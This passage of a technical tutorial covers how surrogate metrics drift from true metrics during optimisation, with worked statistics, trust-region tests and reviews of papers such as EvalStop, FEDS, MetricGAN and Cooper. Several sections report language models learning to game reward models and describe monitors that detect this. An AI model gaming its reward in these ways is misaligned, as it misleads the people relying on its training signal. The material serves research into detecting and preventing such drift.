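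Checking the top-scored outputs finds these failures quickly, but the gap it measures needs to be compared with the same gap at the start of the run. If S has independent errors of standard deviation 0.2, selection error alone makes it overrate the top-scored of 100 equally good outputs by about 0.5 on average, so a gap of that size is not evidence of drift. If the gap was 0.5 at the start of the run and is 0.9 now, with pools of the same size, something has probably changed.

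It makes sense to check both a random sample and the top-scored outputs against the true metric, and to record the results separately. Adding top-scored outputs to the random sample would inflate the estimate of the average error, and averaging over the whole sample would hide the outputs that exploit the surrogate.

### The trust-region test

Evolution control determines when to compute M, but an engineer also needs a rule for acting on the result. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1998), in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, take one from classical optimisation. The optimiser follows S, but only within a set distance of the current point, called the trust radius. It then computes M at the new point and divides the actual gain by the predicted gain. For a step s from output z, the ratio is

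$$\rho=\frac{M(z+s)-M(z)}{S(z+s)-S(z)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the prediction was exact, and a negative ratio means M fell while S rose. The ratio sets the limit on the next step, typically with these thresholds:

| Ratio | Limit on the next step |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Shorter than the step just tried |
| 0.10 to 0.75 | As long as the step just tried |
| Above 0.75 | Longer than the current limit, up to a fixed maximum |

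The optimiser keeps the new point only if the true metric M improved, and otherwise returns to the previous point. It also takes a longer step when the actual gain is well above the predicted gain, since underestimating a gain does no harm here.

In the one-dimensional example, where M(z) = 2z − z² and S is a line of slope 1.5, the step from 0.5 to 1.0 raises S by 0.75 and M by 0.25. The ratio is 0.33, so the optimiser keeps the step and tries another of the same length. From 1.0 to 1.5, S rises by another 0.75 but M falls by 0.25, so the ratio is −0.33. The optimiser goes back to 1.0 and tries shorter steps, all of which lower M, so it stays at the peak. S is 0.54 higher than M there, but this doesn't affect the test, which only compares changes.

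In neural network training, the "step" can be a block of updates. After each block, the engineer computes M on a sample, keeps the new model or restores the previous one, and makes the next block longer or shorter. Alexandrov and colleagues similarly describe the method as a way to decide how much optimisation to do on the surrogate before the next comparison with the true metric.

They also show that the method converges from any starting point to a point where the gradient of M is zero. This guarantee requires S to match M's value and gradient at the current point, so that S is accurate for short enough steps, though they note that approximate gradients can be enough. The value condition is easy to drop, because a constant offset cancels in the ratio above. The gradient condition is an obstacle for a metric such as edit distance, which has no usable gradient to match.

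The two-feature example from the previous section, M = z₁ − z₂ and S = z₁ + 5z₂, shows what happens when the surrogate's gradient points in the wrong direction. A step along the gradient of S lowers M by 4 units for every 26 units it raises S, so the ratio of the change in M to the change in S is about −0.15 however short the step is. The optimiser rejects every step and shortens the next one, so it makes no progress. The test still prevents the optimiser from making M worse, but improving M would need a better surrogate.

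### How many outputs to check

M varies between outputs, so a small sample can show a fall when there is none or miss a real one. The first remedy is to check the same inputs every time. Some recordings are noisier than others and will have a low PESQ whichever model cleans them. Subtracting each recording's earlier score from its current score removes most of that variation.

Let σ be the standard deviation of these paired changes and n the number of recordings. The average change has a standard error of σ/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of an alarm when M has truly fallen by δ, the fall must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

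$$n=\Big(\frac{2.80\,\sigma}{\delta}\Big)^2$$

With σ = 0.3 PESQ points and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 283 recordings. Detecting a fall of 0.10 takes 71, and a fall of 0.025 takes about 1,130. If scores vary between recordings with a standard deviation of 0.6, an unpaired comparison would need about 2,260 recordings in each of two samples to detect a fall of 0.05.

A program can easily compute PESQ on 283 recordings, but ratings from a listening panel are harder to collect and individually noisier. If paired changes in rating had a standard deviation of 1.0, the same test would need more than 3,100 pairs of ratings. A team with a budget for 200 pairs could expect to detect only falls of about 0.2 or more. When a spot-check of human ratings finds no change, the sample may simply have been too small.

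The trust-region ratio needs a large sample too. With 100 recordings and σ = 0.3, the standard error of the actual gain is 0.03. If the predicted gain is 0.10, the ratio has a standard error of 0.3, which is nearly half the distance between the two thresholds. This error grows towards the end of a run, when steps are short and predicted gains are small.

An engineer can use these calculations to judge whether this model has got worse on this kind of input, but not whether training another model the same way would give the same result. In Alavi and Williamson's reinforcement-learning experiment, the uncertainty about the fall in PESQ came from differences between training runs, so adding recordings would not have removed it.

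### Repeated checks and reused data

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Checks in a real run reuse the same recordings and starting scores, so they are not independent. This lowers the chance of at least one false alarm, but it usually stays well above 5%.

One simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of planned checks. With 20 checks, each one uses a level of 0.25%, and the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however the checks are related. Keeping the same power at each check then requires about 538 recordings instead of 283. The loss of power matters less in practice because drift tends to grow. A fall too small to trigger the stricter test at one check will often be large enough a few checks later, so the correction mainly delays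 detection.

Reusing the check set causes a different problem when the engineer also uses it to choose a model. A sensible response to drift is to go back to the saved version with the highest M, as the Quality-Net researchers could. Suppose there are 20 saved versions, all equally good, and their average scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best-scoring version will look about 0.037 better than it is. This is selection error again, now in the measurement of M itself. It is nearly as large as the fall of 0.05 that the check was meant to detect, and testing the chosen version on the same recordings will not reveal it.

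A run needs a second set of inputs that is never used to decide when to stop, pick a version or adjust a setting. The true metric, M, is computed on this set once, at the end. The second set is also needed if the check results are used to train the surrogate, S, because S will then fit the checked outputs unusually well.

### EvalStop

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a stopping rule that avoids significance tests. They intended it for companies that train language models for many customers on shared processors, where a run that has passed its peak wastes computing that another customer could use. At each check, the program compares the model's score on a real evaluation with the previous score. After two falls in a row, it stops the run and keeps the best saved version.

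They tested the rule only in simulation, without training any language models. A program generated score curves for 200 jobs at a time, 80% of which were training runs against a reward model. The stopping rules had to distinguish between two kinds of these runs. In 60% of them, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the other 40%, it kept improving until the end, with some noise.

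| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in a row (EvalStop) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every reward-model run at 65% | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

Precision is the share of stopped runs that were declining, and recall is the share of declining runs that the rule stopped. The training loss did badly because it levels off at about the same point whether or not the run is declining.

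The false-positive rates probably understate the risk to healthy reward-model runs. Zhang and colleagues describe them as rates among those runs, but they report 64.5% for a rule that stops every reward-model run, which should be 100%. The lower figure would make sense if the denominator also includes the 20% of jobs that are of other types, which never decline in the simulation. Without those jobs, EvalStop's rate among healthy reward-model runs would be about 2.3%, which is still low.

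The rule saved more computing when checks were more frequent. It saved 24.1% of the planned computing with a check after every 5% of a run, 9.9% with the default interval of 15%, and 0.7% with an interval of 30%, where two falls in a row came too late to matter. At the default setting, the share of computing spent after a run's peak fell only from 34.5% to 26.9%. Frequent checks also give noise more chances to produce two falls in a row, but Zhang and colleagues don't report precision for the different intervals.

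Scores typically drop by 0.10 to 0.30 after the peak. When the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.01 to 0.05, precision fell from 100% to 91.3% and recall from 100% to 88.9%. At 0.12, precision was 81.1% and recall was 69.6%. The stopping rule stopped 127 jobs on average, instead of 93, when it required only one fall in the score, and 2 when it required four.

The simulation leaves out runs that level off without declining, which are common. If the true score is flat and the noise is independent, any three consecutive scores have a one in six chance of being in descending order. Over six checks, roughly what the default interval allows, the chance of at least two falls in a row is 52%, so the rule would stop about half of such runs. Stopping a run that no longer improves does little harm, but it would be wrong to conclude that the run had overoptimised its reward. Comparing each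 score with the best so far, and requiring a drop larger than the noise, would better distinguish levelling off from decline. Zhang and colleagues say the main test still missing is replaying the rule on records of real training runs.

### Checking every sample in FEDS

Edit distance takes so little compute that sampling is unnecessary. In *FEDS*, Patel and Matas compute it for every training example and train the text reader only on examples where the surrogate is accurate. Since edit distance is a whole number, rounding the surrogate's prediction gives the right answer when the error is below 0.5. They set the limit at 0.25, the middle of this range, because a smaller limit would discard too many examples and a larger one would let too much noise through.

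They first trained the reader for 300,000 steps on cross-entropy, then for 20,000 steps on the filtered surrogate. In the second stage, they alternated between refitting the surrogate on the reader's current outputs and training the reader. Their plots show that the surrogate failed to meet the filter's limit on a large fraction of examples, although it improved during training. In a run with a frozen surrogate, the share of examples that fail such a filter would be a convenient measure of drift.

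The comparison was with the 2020 method, which uses no filter and needs an additional generator of random words. Patel repeats the results in his thesis, with two sets of training data for the reader:

| Training | Total edit distance, synthetic data | Total edit distance, with added real images |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 4,079 | 3,050 |
| Surrogate, no filter | 3,832 | 2,961 |
| Surrogate with filter | 3,623 | 2,809 |

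The filter raised the improvement from 6.1% to 11.2% in the first case and from 2.9% to 7.9% in the second. These totals count three of the seven test collections twice, in versions of different sizes. Counting only the larger versions gives 12.3% instead of 11.2%, so the double counting doesn't change the conclusion.

The reported gain in whole-word accuracy is less reliable. Accuracy rose from 85.6% to 86.5% in the first case, which is about 6% fewer misread words, but *FEDS* gives the reduction as 9.5%. For the second case, the results section gives a reduction of 7.9% and the conclusion gives 10.3%. The accuracies in the table support the lower figure.

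The loss function printed in *FEDS* also doesn't match the description. Let e be the true edit distance and ê the surrogate's prediction, so that lower is better for both. The text says that, within the limit, the reader learns to minimise ê. The printed loss is

$$\ell=\min\big(|\hat e-e|,\ \lambda\big),\qquad \lambda=0.25$$

The filter itself works as described. When the error exceeds λ, the loss is constant and its gradient is zero. Below λ, a tiny change in the reader's output usually leaves e unchanged, so the gradient is that of ê, with a plus sign if ê is above e and a minus sign if it is below. Training therefore moves ê towards e, whether or not that means a lower edit distance:

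| True distance e | Prediction ê | Effect of a training step on ê |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Lowers it towards 0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | Lowers it towards 2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | Raises it towards 2 |
| 2 | 2.4 | None (filtered out) |

In the third row, the reader gets two letters wrong, and the loss pushes its output towards a higher predicted distance. A loss that matched the text would equal ê when |ê − e| is at most λ and zero otherwise, with the filter treated as a constant.

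The mismatch is unlikely to be a misprint in one formula, because the step-by-step algorithm in *FEDS* also uses the printed loss. Patel's thesis, two years later, repeats the formula, the algorithm and the description unchanged. The program that produced the results may have used the loss described in the text, or the printed loss may have helped. For words the reader already gets right, which are most of them, e is 0 and ê can't be negative, so both losses lower ê and make the reader more certain of the correct answer. It's impossible to tell from the published results which loss produced them, so anyone reimplementing the method should test both.

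Whichever loss is right, the filter is also limited because it checks the surrogate's value and not its gradient. The gains suggest that, in this task, the gradient was useful often enough when the value was accurate for the filter to help. To check a gradient, an engineer has to take a step and recompute M, as the trust-region test does.

### Locating the onset without a reference score

Sometimes nobody can compute M during the run. This is common when a language model trains another one by grading its answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria). The grader is then the surrogate, and there is no separate score for the quality it is supposed to measure.

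To test detectors of reward hacking, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known flaw in the reward and withheld information about it from the detectors. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following and health questions. The reward was an ordinary grader's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise, certain words or a fixed layout. The ordinary grader's score alone served as the reference for quality. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of task and feature.

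Wang and colleagues dated the onset of drift using the average gap between the reward and the reference score, and the share of top-scored answers that contained the planted feature. They defined the onset as the first step at which both signals exceeded their thresholds. They repeated this for 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. In four of the runs, the 12 estimates lay within 14 steps of each other. For the layout feature, they ranged from step 301 to step 443 because the model adopted it gradually. So even when the reference score is available, the estimated start of drift can depend heavily on the choice of thresholds.

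The detectors had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and, in most cases, the total reward, but never the reference score. The best was a language-model agent that compared early and late answers to identify features that might be exploited, then wrote programs to count those features at different steps. It found the onset in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. In one run it placed the onset at step 482 when it was at 478. Its worst estimate was step 383 for the layout onset at 301. General coding agents given the same files also raised an alarm in every run, but their average errors ranged from 33 to 70 steps.

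Two simpler monitors read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. Each missed three of the six runs, and giving one of them the reward did not help. A single answer that ends with a polite phrase looks normal. The evidence is that almost every answer now ends that way, and a monitor can't detect that change by looking at one step at a time.

These results show that a record of outputs can partly replace a reference score, but the conditions were favourable. Each run had only one planted fault. The agent also worked after the run had ended, with the late answers available for comparison, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how soon it would raise an alarm during training. Because all six runs contained an exploit, the comparison can't measure a false-alarm rate.

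*SimHack* (2026) tries to forecast the onset before the run starts, using a small simulator of how the model's behaviour will change under a given training recipe. Across 33 recipes, its median error was 11.3% of the time to onset, and the recipes it ranked as earlier mostly failed earlier (a rank correlation of 0.85). Such a forecast could help a team decide when to check. If it puts the onset at step 400, an error of 11.3% is about 45 steps, and a team with only a few rounds of human ratings could concentrate them around that point. The team would still need some earlier checks, because half of the forecasts had larger errors.

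## Retraining the surrogate on the optimiser's own outputs

Spot-checks can help to correct drift as well as detect it, because each checked output and its true score under M form a training example for the surrogate S. The engineer refits S on the checked outputs, trains the task model against the new S for a while, checks again, and repeats. S then needs to be accurate only near the current outputs, and every round adds data there.

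### MetricGAN

After finding that the frozen Quality-Net's gradient soon went wrong, the same researchers and a colleague built *MetricGAN*, which alternates between the two kinds of update. The name comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces outputs and a discriminator learns to label them 0 and real data 1. MetricGAN replaces the label 0 with the output's true score, so the discriminator becomes a surrogate for the metric.

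Let x be a noisy recording, y the clean original and G(x) the enhanced version, and rescale M so that its best value is 1. The loss for the surrogate is

$$L_S=\mathbb{E}\big[(S(y,y)-1)^2+(S(G(x),y)-M(G(x),y))^2\big]$$

The first term fixes the top of the scale by giving clean speech a score of 1. The second fits S to the true scores of the current outputs. The loss for the generator is

$$L_G=\mathbb{E}\big[(S(G(x),y)-s)^2\big]$$

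where s is the score to aim for, normally 1. Each iteration has three steps:

1. The generator enhances a batch of noisy recordings.
2. The program computes M on the results and fits S to those scores.
3. With S held fixed, the generator's weights move in the direction that brings its predicted score closer to s.

The test used 2,000 recordings from the TIMIT corpus, with four types of noise absent from training. The generator had the same structure in every case and differed only in its training.

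| Training | PESQ | Intelligibility (STOI) |
|---|---|---|
| None (noisy speech) | 1.628 | 0.702 |
| L1 loss (average absolute error) | 2.033 | 0.753 |
| L1 loss plus an ordinary discriminator | 2.002 | 0.751 |
| Policy gradients (reinforcement learning on PESQ) | 2.098 | 0.743 |
| MetricGAN on PESQ | 2.133 | 0.760 |

Policy gradients needed a generator already trained with the L1 loss, while MetricGAN started from scratch. In a listening test, 15 people compared 20 pairs of recordings for each pair of methods. They significantly preferred MetricGAN to the L1 loss, both alone and combined with an ordinary discriminator. They did not compare MetricGAN with policy gradients, and the two methods' PESQ scores differed by only 0.035.

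None of these models trained against a frozen surrogate, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from refitting.

### The error before refitting

In each round, the program computes the true metric on the optimiser's new outputs before it retrains the surrogate on them. The old surrogate was not trained on these outputs, so its error on them measures the drift since the last retraining. Recording this error requires no extra evaluations of the true metric. The error on the same outputs just after retraining is much less useful, because the surrogate has now been trained on them. It can be close to zero even if the surrogate is about to steer the optimiser in the wrong direction.

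This happens in the earlier two-feature example, where M = z₁ − z₂, S = z₁ + 5z₂ and every output so far has z₂ = 0. A step of size 0.1 along the gradient of S adds 0.1 to z₁ and 0.5 to z₂. S predicts a gain of 2.6, but M falls by 0.4, so the error before refitting is 3.0. Now suppose the engineer refits S on the new outputs alone. They all have z₂ = 0.5, so subtracting 3 from the old surrogate is enough to match M perfectly:

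$$S=z_1+5z_2-3$$

The error after refitting is zero. But the gradient is still (1, 5), and the next step lowers M by another 0.4.

Pooling the old outputs with the new ones solves the problem. The pooled set then contains two values of z₂, and the only linear surrogate that fits all the data is z₁ − z₂, which has the right gradient.

If the error before refitting grows from round to round, the task model is probably moving too far between refits. This error only measures how far the surrogate's values are from M, so it's worth computing the trust-region ratio too. The ratio also needs no extra computation of M if the engineer checks the same inputs in every round. In the example the ratio is negative, so the surrogate got the direction of the change in M wrong as well as the value.

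### Forgetting and replay

Refitting S only on recent outputs can also make it lose accuracy it once had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose S overrates muffled speech, so the task model starts to muffle its output. The next refit corrects the error, and the task model switches to producing speech with a faint hiss, which S also overrates. After several refits on data with hiss but no muffled speech, S can start to overrate muffled speech again, and the task model can go back to producing it.

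A replay buffer guards against this by storing past outputs with their true scores. At each refit, the program draws a share of the buffer and trains S on it along with the new outputs. *MetricGAN+*, a 2021 revision of MetricGAN, tested different shares on VoiceBank-DEMAND:

| Share of the buffer replayed | PESQ | Predicted rating for background noise (CBAK) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.82 | 3.38 |
| 10% | 3.02 | 3.23 |
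| 20% | 3.05 | 3.15 |

A share of 30% brought no further improvement. The original MetricGAN already replayed 10%, so the revision gained only 0.03 from replay. Adding the unprocessed noisy recordings to the surrogate's data helped more, raising PESQ from 2.95 to 3.02. These recordings keep S accurate on poor speech, which the generator soon stops producing. Most of the rest of the rise from 2.86 to 3.15 came from changes to the input scaling and the generator's output layer, which are unrelated to the surrogate's data.

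These are single figures with no measure of spread across repeated runs. The predicted rating for background noise also got worse as PESQ improved, so replay helped the generator raise the chosen metric without improving every aspect of the speech.

Replay needs no new values of M, but it slows training. With 100 new outputs per epoch, the buffer holds 10,000 after 100 epochs, and replaying 20% of it means training on 2,000 old outputs for every 100 new ones. Replay also gives S more data in total, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of less forgetting from the benefit of a larger training set.

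### Reward models with new labels

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares training with a frozen reward model to training with one updated at every step, a comparison the MetricGAN experiment lacks. The researchers trained two small language models on mathematics problems, using a reward model that estimates whether an answer matches a reference answer.

The labels came from Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. When Math-Verify accepts an answer, it is right 96% of the time, but it misses 37% of correct answers, often because of unusual formatting. Each update used one of the model's own answers that Math-Verify had accepted and a version that a second language model had rewritten to be wrong.

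| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Math-Verify used directly | 57.5% | 42.2% |

These are average accuracies over five benchmarks. (For the first two Qwen entries, *Cooper* gives averages of 54.93% and 38.91%, which don't match its own benchmark scores. The collapse was worse than the published average suggests.)

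The updates prevented the collapse. An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted this, because the reward model's score on a standard benchmark barely changed, from 89.4% before training to about 89.7% throughout the updates. However, the updated reward model beat Math-Verify by only half a percentage point, so most of the benefit was available without any surrogate.

Collecting human preferences at every step is too slow, so developers collect them in rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds, using a large reward model in place of human raters. In each round they collected preferences between the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimised a language model against it.

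The gap between the surrogate and the true score narrowed with each round. Under heavy optimisation, the true score fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. Most methods gained little after the third round, though, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth whatever the settings.

Training the reward model on preferences pooled from all rounds worked best. This could be because the pooled data still included examples of old errors, or simply because there was more of it. Wolf and colleagues also trained on a sample drawn from all rounds but the same size as one round's data, which worked only slightly better than training on the latest round alone. In this experiment, the amount of data probably mattered more than the inclusion of earlier rounds.

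### Retraining without new labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to avoid the cost of new labels by reweighting the old ones. Each original example is a pair of answers, a and b, with a label for the better one. If π₁ is the model that wrote them and πᵢ is the current model, the weight of the pair is

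$$w=\frac{\pi_i(a)\,\pi_i(b)}{\pi_1(a)\,\pi_1(b)}$$

The refit gives more weight to pairs that the current model is likely to write, so the reward model should be more accurate on the current model's outputs. On a summarisation task judged by a larger reward model, summaries beat the reference 62.9% of the time after ordinary training, 71.4% after one refit and 73.6% after two.

Much of this gain may come from a change to the KL penalty. At each refit, Ackermann and colleagues also moved the penalty's reference point from the starting model to the current one, which lets the model move further from where it started. In a test with one random seed, ordinary training reached 59.6%. Moving the reference point while keeping the old reward model gave 67.5%, and adding one refit gave 68.6%. The last difference is well within the variation between seeds. The weights are also very weak, because the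 researchers raise them to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, so a pair that has become a million times more likely counts for only about 1.4% more.

They also found that refitting more often made the results worse. They suspect this is because each refit resets the part of the training program that predicts future reward, which then needs time to become accurate again.

*CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) refits the surrogate on new outputs, but without true scores for them. The surrogate learns to rank good real videos above both poor real videos and the video generator's current outputs. When the surrogate was frozen, its score rose while the videos lost motion and detail. Refitting it continually helped only for a while. In one run with continual refitting, the average of six quality measures rose from 81.4 before training to 83.6 at step 300, then fell to 73.4 by step 750. The fall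 came from a single measure, the amount of motion, which dropped from 90 to 19 as the generator learned to make nearly still videos.

The full CoRe method keeps the generator's internal features close to those of real videos and stops rewarding an output once it scores as well as a matching real one. Its average reached 84.05 at step 600, but Su and colleagues don't report the average at step 750, when the other run had collapsed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a surrogate and a task model can fail in this way, settling on shared shortcuts when they adapt to each other without outside grounding.

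Retraining can also target known exploits. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model for clinical counselling against a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. They used a list of such habits to build about 15,000 pairs in which the better reply had none and the worse reply had at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 examples, retrained the reward model and ran the optimisation again. The score on an outside benchmark again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new.

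This is evidence against fixing a reward model by patching the faults found so far. It is weaker evidence against retraining in general, because no psychologist labelled the new pairs. A language model identified the habits, and the old reward model chose the better replies, so its other errors could pass into the new data.

### Responding to an alarm

When a check shows that M is falling, the engineer can stop and keep the best saved model, go back and take smaller steps, or retrain the surrogate.

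Stopping requires no further labels and prevents most of the damage. In the experiments by Baldo and colleagues, the best saved counselling model scored 3.69 on the benchmark and the final one 3.37. For creative writing, the figures were 58.9 and 54.8. But stopping also gives up any improvement that a better reward could have produced. Baldo and colleagues also had a language model look for new exploits every five steps, and subtracted a penalty for each exploit from the reward. With these penalties, the final models scored 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for creative writing, higher than the best saved models from the runs without them.

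The model chosen as best also depends on the metric. In *MetricGAN-U*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained an enhancement model to raise DNSMOS, a predictor of listeners' ratings. The version with the highest validation PESQ scored 2.45 on PESQ in the final test, but its DNSMOS was 2.891, below the 3.048 of the untreated noisy speech. The version from the end of the run scored 2.13 on PESQ and 3.151 on DNSMOS. Fifteen listeners rated this final version above the noisy speech (3.56 against 3.08), but they didn't rate the version with the higher PESQ.

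Going back and taking smaller steps, as in the trust-region test, helps only if short steps that raise S also raise M. If M falls even after one short step from the best saved model, S needs new data.

Wolf and colleagues found that restarting the task model from the original in every round of retraining worked most reliably. When they continued from the latest model, it did not recover from the overoptimisation of earlier rounds, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a point between the original and latest models gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover. They did not test restarting from the best saved model, which would keep more of the earlier progress. Their results suggest discarding an overoptimised model but keeping its outputs, since these are labelled examples of the surrogate's errors.

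### The cost and quality of M

The evidence for retraining is strongest when each round adds new values of M, so the main obstacle is the time and effort needed to obtain them. MetricGAN+ scores 100 new outputs per epoch, or 10,000 over 100 epochs, which is feasible with PESQ but not with a listening panel. Even in Wolf and colleagues' small simulation, four rounds of training took about 35 hours on one processor, and scoring the results with the stand-in for human raters took another 18 hours.

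The method is therefore easiest to use when a surrogate is least needed. If M is practical to compute at every step, reinforcement learning can often use it directly, as the Math-Verify results show. A refitted surrogate can still be useful in that case if its gradient makes training more efficient, or if it recognises good outputs that a strict rule would miss.

Retraining also can't correct flaws in M itself. In *Boosting Objective Scores of a Speech Enhancement Model by MetricGAN Post-processing*, further training with a refitted surrogate raised PESQ from 2.966 to 3.104. The researchers warn that this kind of training can add high-frequency noise, because PESQ doesn't measure differences in that range.

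Fu and colleagues met a similar problem when they trained MetricGAN-U to remove echo. Their metric, SRMR, is the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations in a recording's loudness, since echo adds fast ones. The model could easily push SRMR above 10, compared with about 6 for the untreated recordings, by amplifying the slow fluctuations of the speech. To prevent this, they added a penalty for changing the recording too much.

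## Rank correlation between surrogate and metric along the trajectory

A spot-check gives two scores, S and M, for each output it covers. The earlier checks compared the sizes of these scores or of their changes. Rank correlation uses only their order, measuring how often S and M put two outputs in the same order. Some optimisers use only the order of the surrogate's scores, and in several evolutionary searches rank correlation determines how long the surrogate is used.

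### Kendall's tau

Take n outputs and compare every pair of them. Let C be the number of pairs that S and M put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Kendall's tau is

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

It is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, every pair counts towards either C or D. If d is the share of misordered pairs, then τ = (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d, so

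$$d=\frac{1-\tau}{2}$$

For example, suppose four recordings have true scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and S gives them 1.2, 1.9, 3.5 and 3.1. S puts only the last two in the wrong order, which is one of the six pairs, so tau is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67.

Ties complicate this for a metric such as edit distance, which takes only whole numbers. Suppose five of ten words have a distance of 0, the other five have distinct nonzero distances, and S never ranks a worse word above a better one. Ten of the 45 pairs tie on M, so tau is 35/45 = 0.78 even though S misorders no pairs. A common correction replaces the denominator with the square root of the product of the number of pairs untied on M and the number untied on S, but this raises tau only to 0.88. The share of misordered pairs among those not tied on M is easier to interpret here.

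### When order matters more than value

Most of the algorithms below build on CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a standard search method for problems without gradients. In each generation, it draws candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them by score, then moves and reshapes the distribution to favour the better ones. Cubing every score would not change any step, because the ranking would stay the same.

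Mean squared error can be a poor guide to how well a surrogate ranks candidates. Suppose three candidates have true scores of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. One surrogate overrates each by 0.5, so its mean squared error is 0.25, but it ranks them correctly. Another predicts 1.15, 1.10 and 1.05, so its mean squared error is only 0.015, but it ranks them in reverse. Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Surrogate-Assisted Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy*, cite earlier work by Jin showing that mean squared error correlates poorly with a surrogate's ability to select the right candidates. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) reports that, in searches limited to a fixed set of past results, a surrogate's squared error also had little relation to the quality of the final design, while a ranking measure tracked it well.

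Gradient training, unlike selection, depends on the slope of S. The rippled surrogate from the earlier example has a tau of 0.92, yet it slopes the wrong way at nearly half of all points. A high tau is therefore much weaker evidence when you train through S than when you use S to select.

### Current outputs, checkpoints and the test set

An engineer can calculate tau over the current model's outputs, over the average scores of successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model), or over the test set collected before the run. Only the first two describe the trajectory. If the surrogate is frozen, the test-set correlation does not change during the run.

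It can also be far from the correlation that matters. Ignoring ties, UTMOSv2's agreement with listeners corresponds to a tau of 0.80 on older synthetic speech and only 0.06 on clean commercial speech. (A bound based on KL divergence limits how much the ranking error can grow as outputs move away from the test distribution.)

The correlation over current outputs can miss drift that the correlation over checkpoints shows. In the two-feature example, if all the outputs at any one stage share the same z₂, S ranks them in the same order as M, so tau over current outputs is 1. But each update raises z₂, which raises average S and lowers average M, so tau over the checkpoints is −1.

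In the one-dimensional example, where M peaks at z = 1 and S keeps rising, the correlation over checkpoints falls later than the correlation among current outputs. Suppose the engineer saves a checkpoint at every 0.1 from z = 0.5 to z = 1.2. Of the 28 pairs of checkpoints, S orders 22 correctly and 4 wrongly, and 2 tie on M, so tau is 0.64. Among current outputs, which lie between 1.1 and 1.3, tau is already −1. Using only the last three checkpoints also gives −1, but, as with EvalStop, noise can easily produce the same result in a run that has only levelled off.

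Pooling outputs from different stages can also inflate tau. Suppose an engineer combines ten outputs from the start of the run with ten current ones, and every current output is better than every early one. S orders all 100 pairs between the two groups correctly, but does no better than chance within each group. Tau over the pool is then about 100/190, or 0.53, even though S no longer gives a useful ranking of the current outputs.

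### Errors at the top of the ranking

Tau gives every pair the same weight, but for most optimisers the best candidates matter more than the rest. If S reverses the true top five of ten outputs and orders every other pair correctly, it misorders 10 of the 45 pairs, so tau is (35 − 10)/45 = 0.56. Among the top five, tau is −1, and someone who uses S to pick the single best output will get the fifth best.

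The same surrogate would do no harm to a search that keeps the top five and weights them equally. Akimoto (2022), in *Monotone Improvement of Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms with a Surrogate Function*, shows that a search can work perfectly with a poor tau. Suppose it keeps the best three of ten, and S reverses the order within those three and within the other seven. S misorders 24 pairs and orders 21 correctly, so tau is −0.07, yet the search keeps exactly the right candidates. (Akimoto states that tau is always negative in arrangements of this kind. When the search keeps five of ten, it is actually +0.11.)

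Akimoto therefore suggests correlating the weights that candidates receive under S with those they would receive under M. In this example that correlation is 1. Someone who picks one output from many can check more directly by finding the rank under M of S's top output.

Tau also tends to fall as a run succeeds, even if the surrogate's errors stay the same size. Suppose M is normally distributed over the current outputs with standard deviation s, and S equals M plus an independent normal error with standard deviation e. Then

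$$\tau=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

With s = 0.6 and e = 0.2, tau is 0.80. If the optimiser then narrows its outputs until s = 0.1, tau drops to 0.30, although e has not changed. The engineer can look at the spread of S − M to tell whether tau dropped because the outputs narrowed or because the errors grew. If that spread has not grown, the outputs have become more alike, which makes S less useful for choosing between them but no less accurate.

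### Sampling noise

If S and M are independent and there are no ties, the standard deviation of tau over n outputs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

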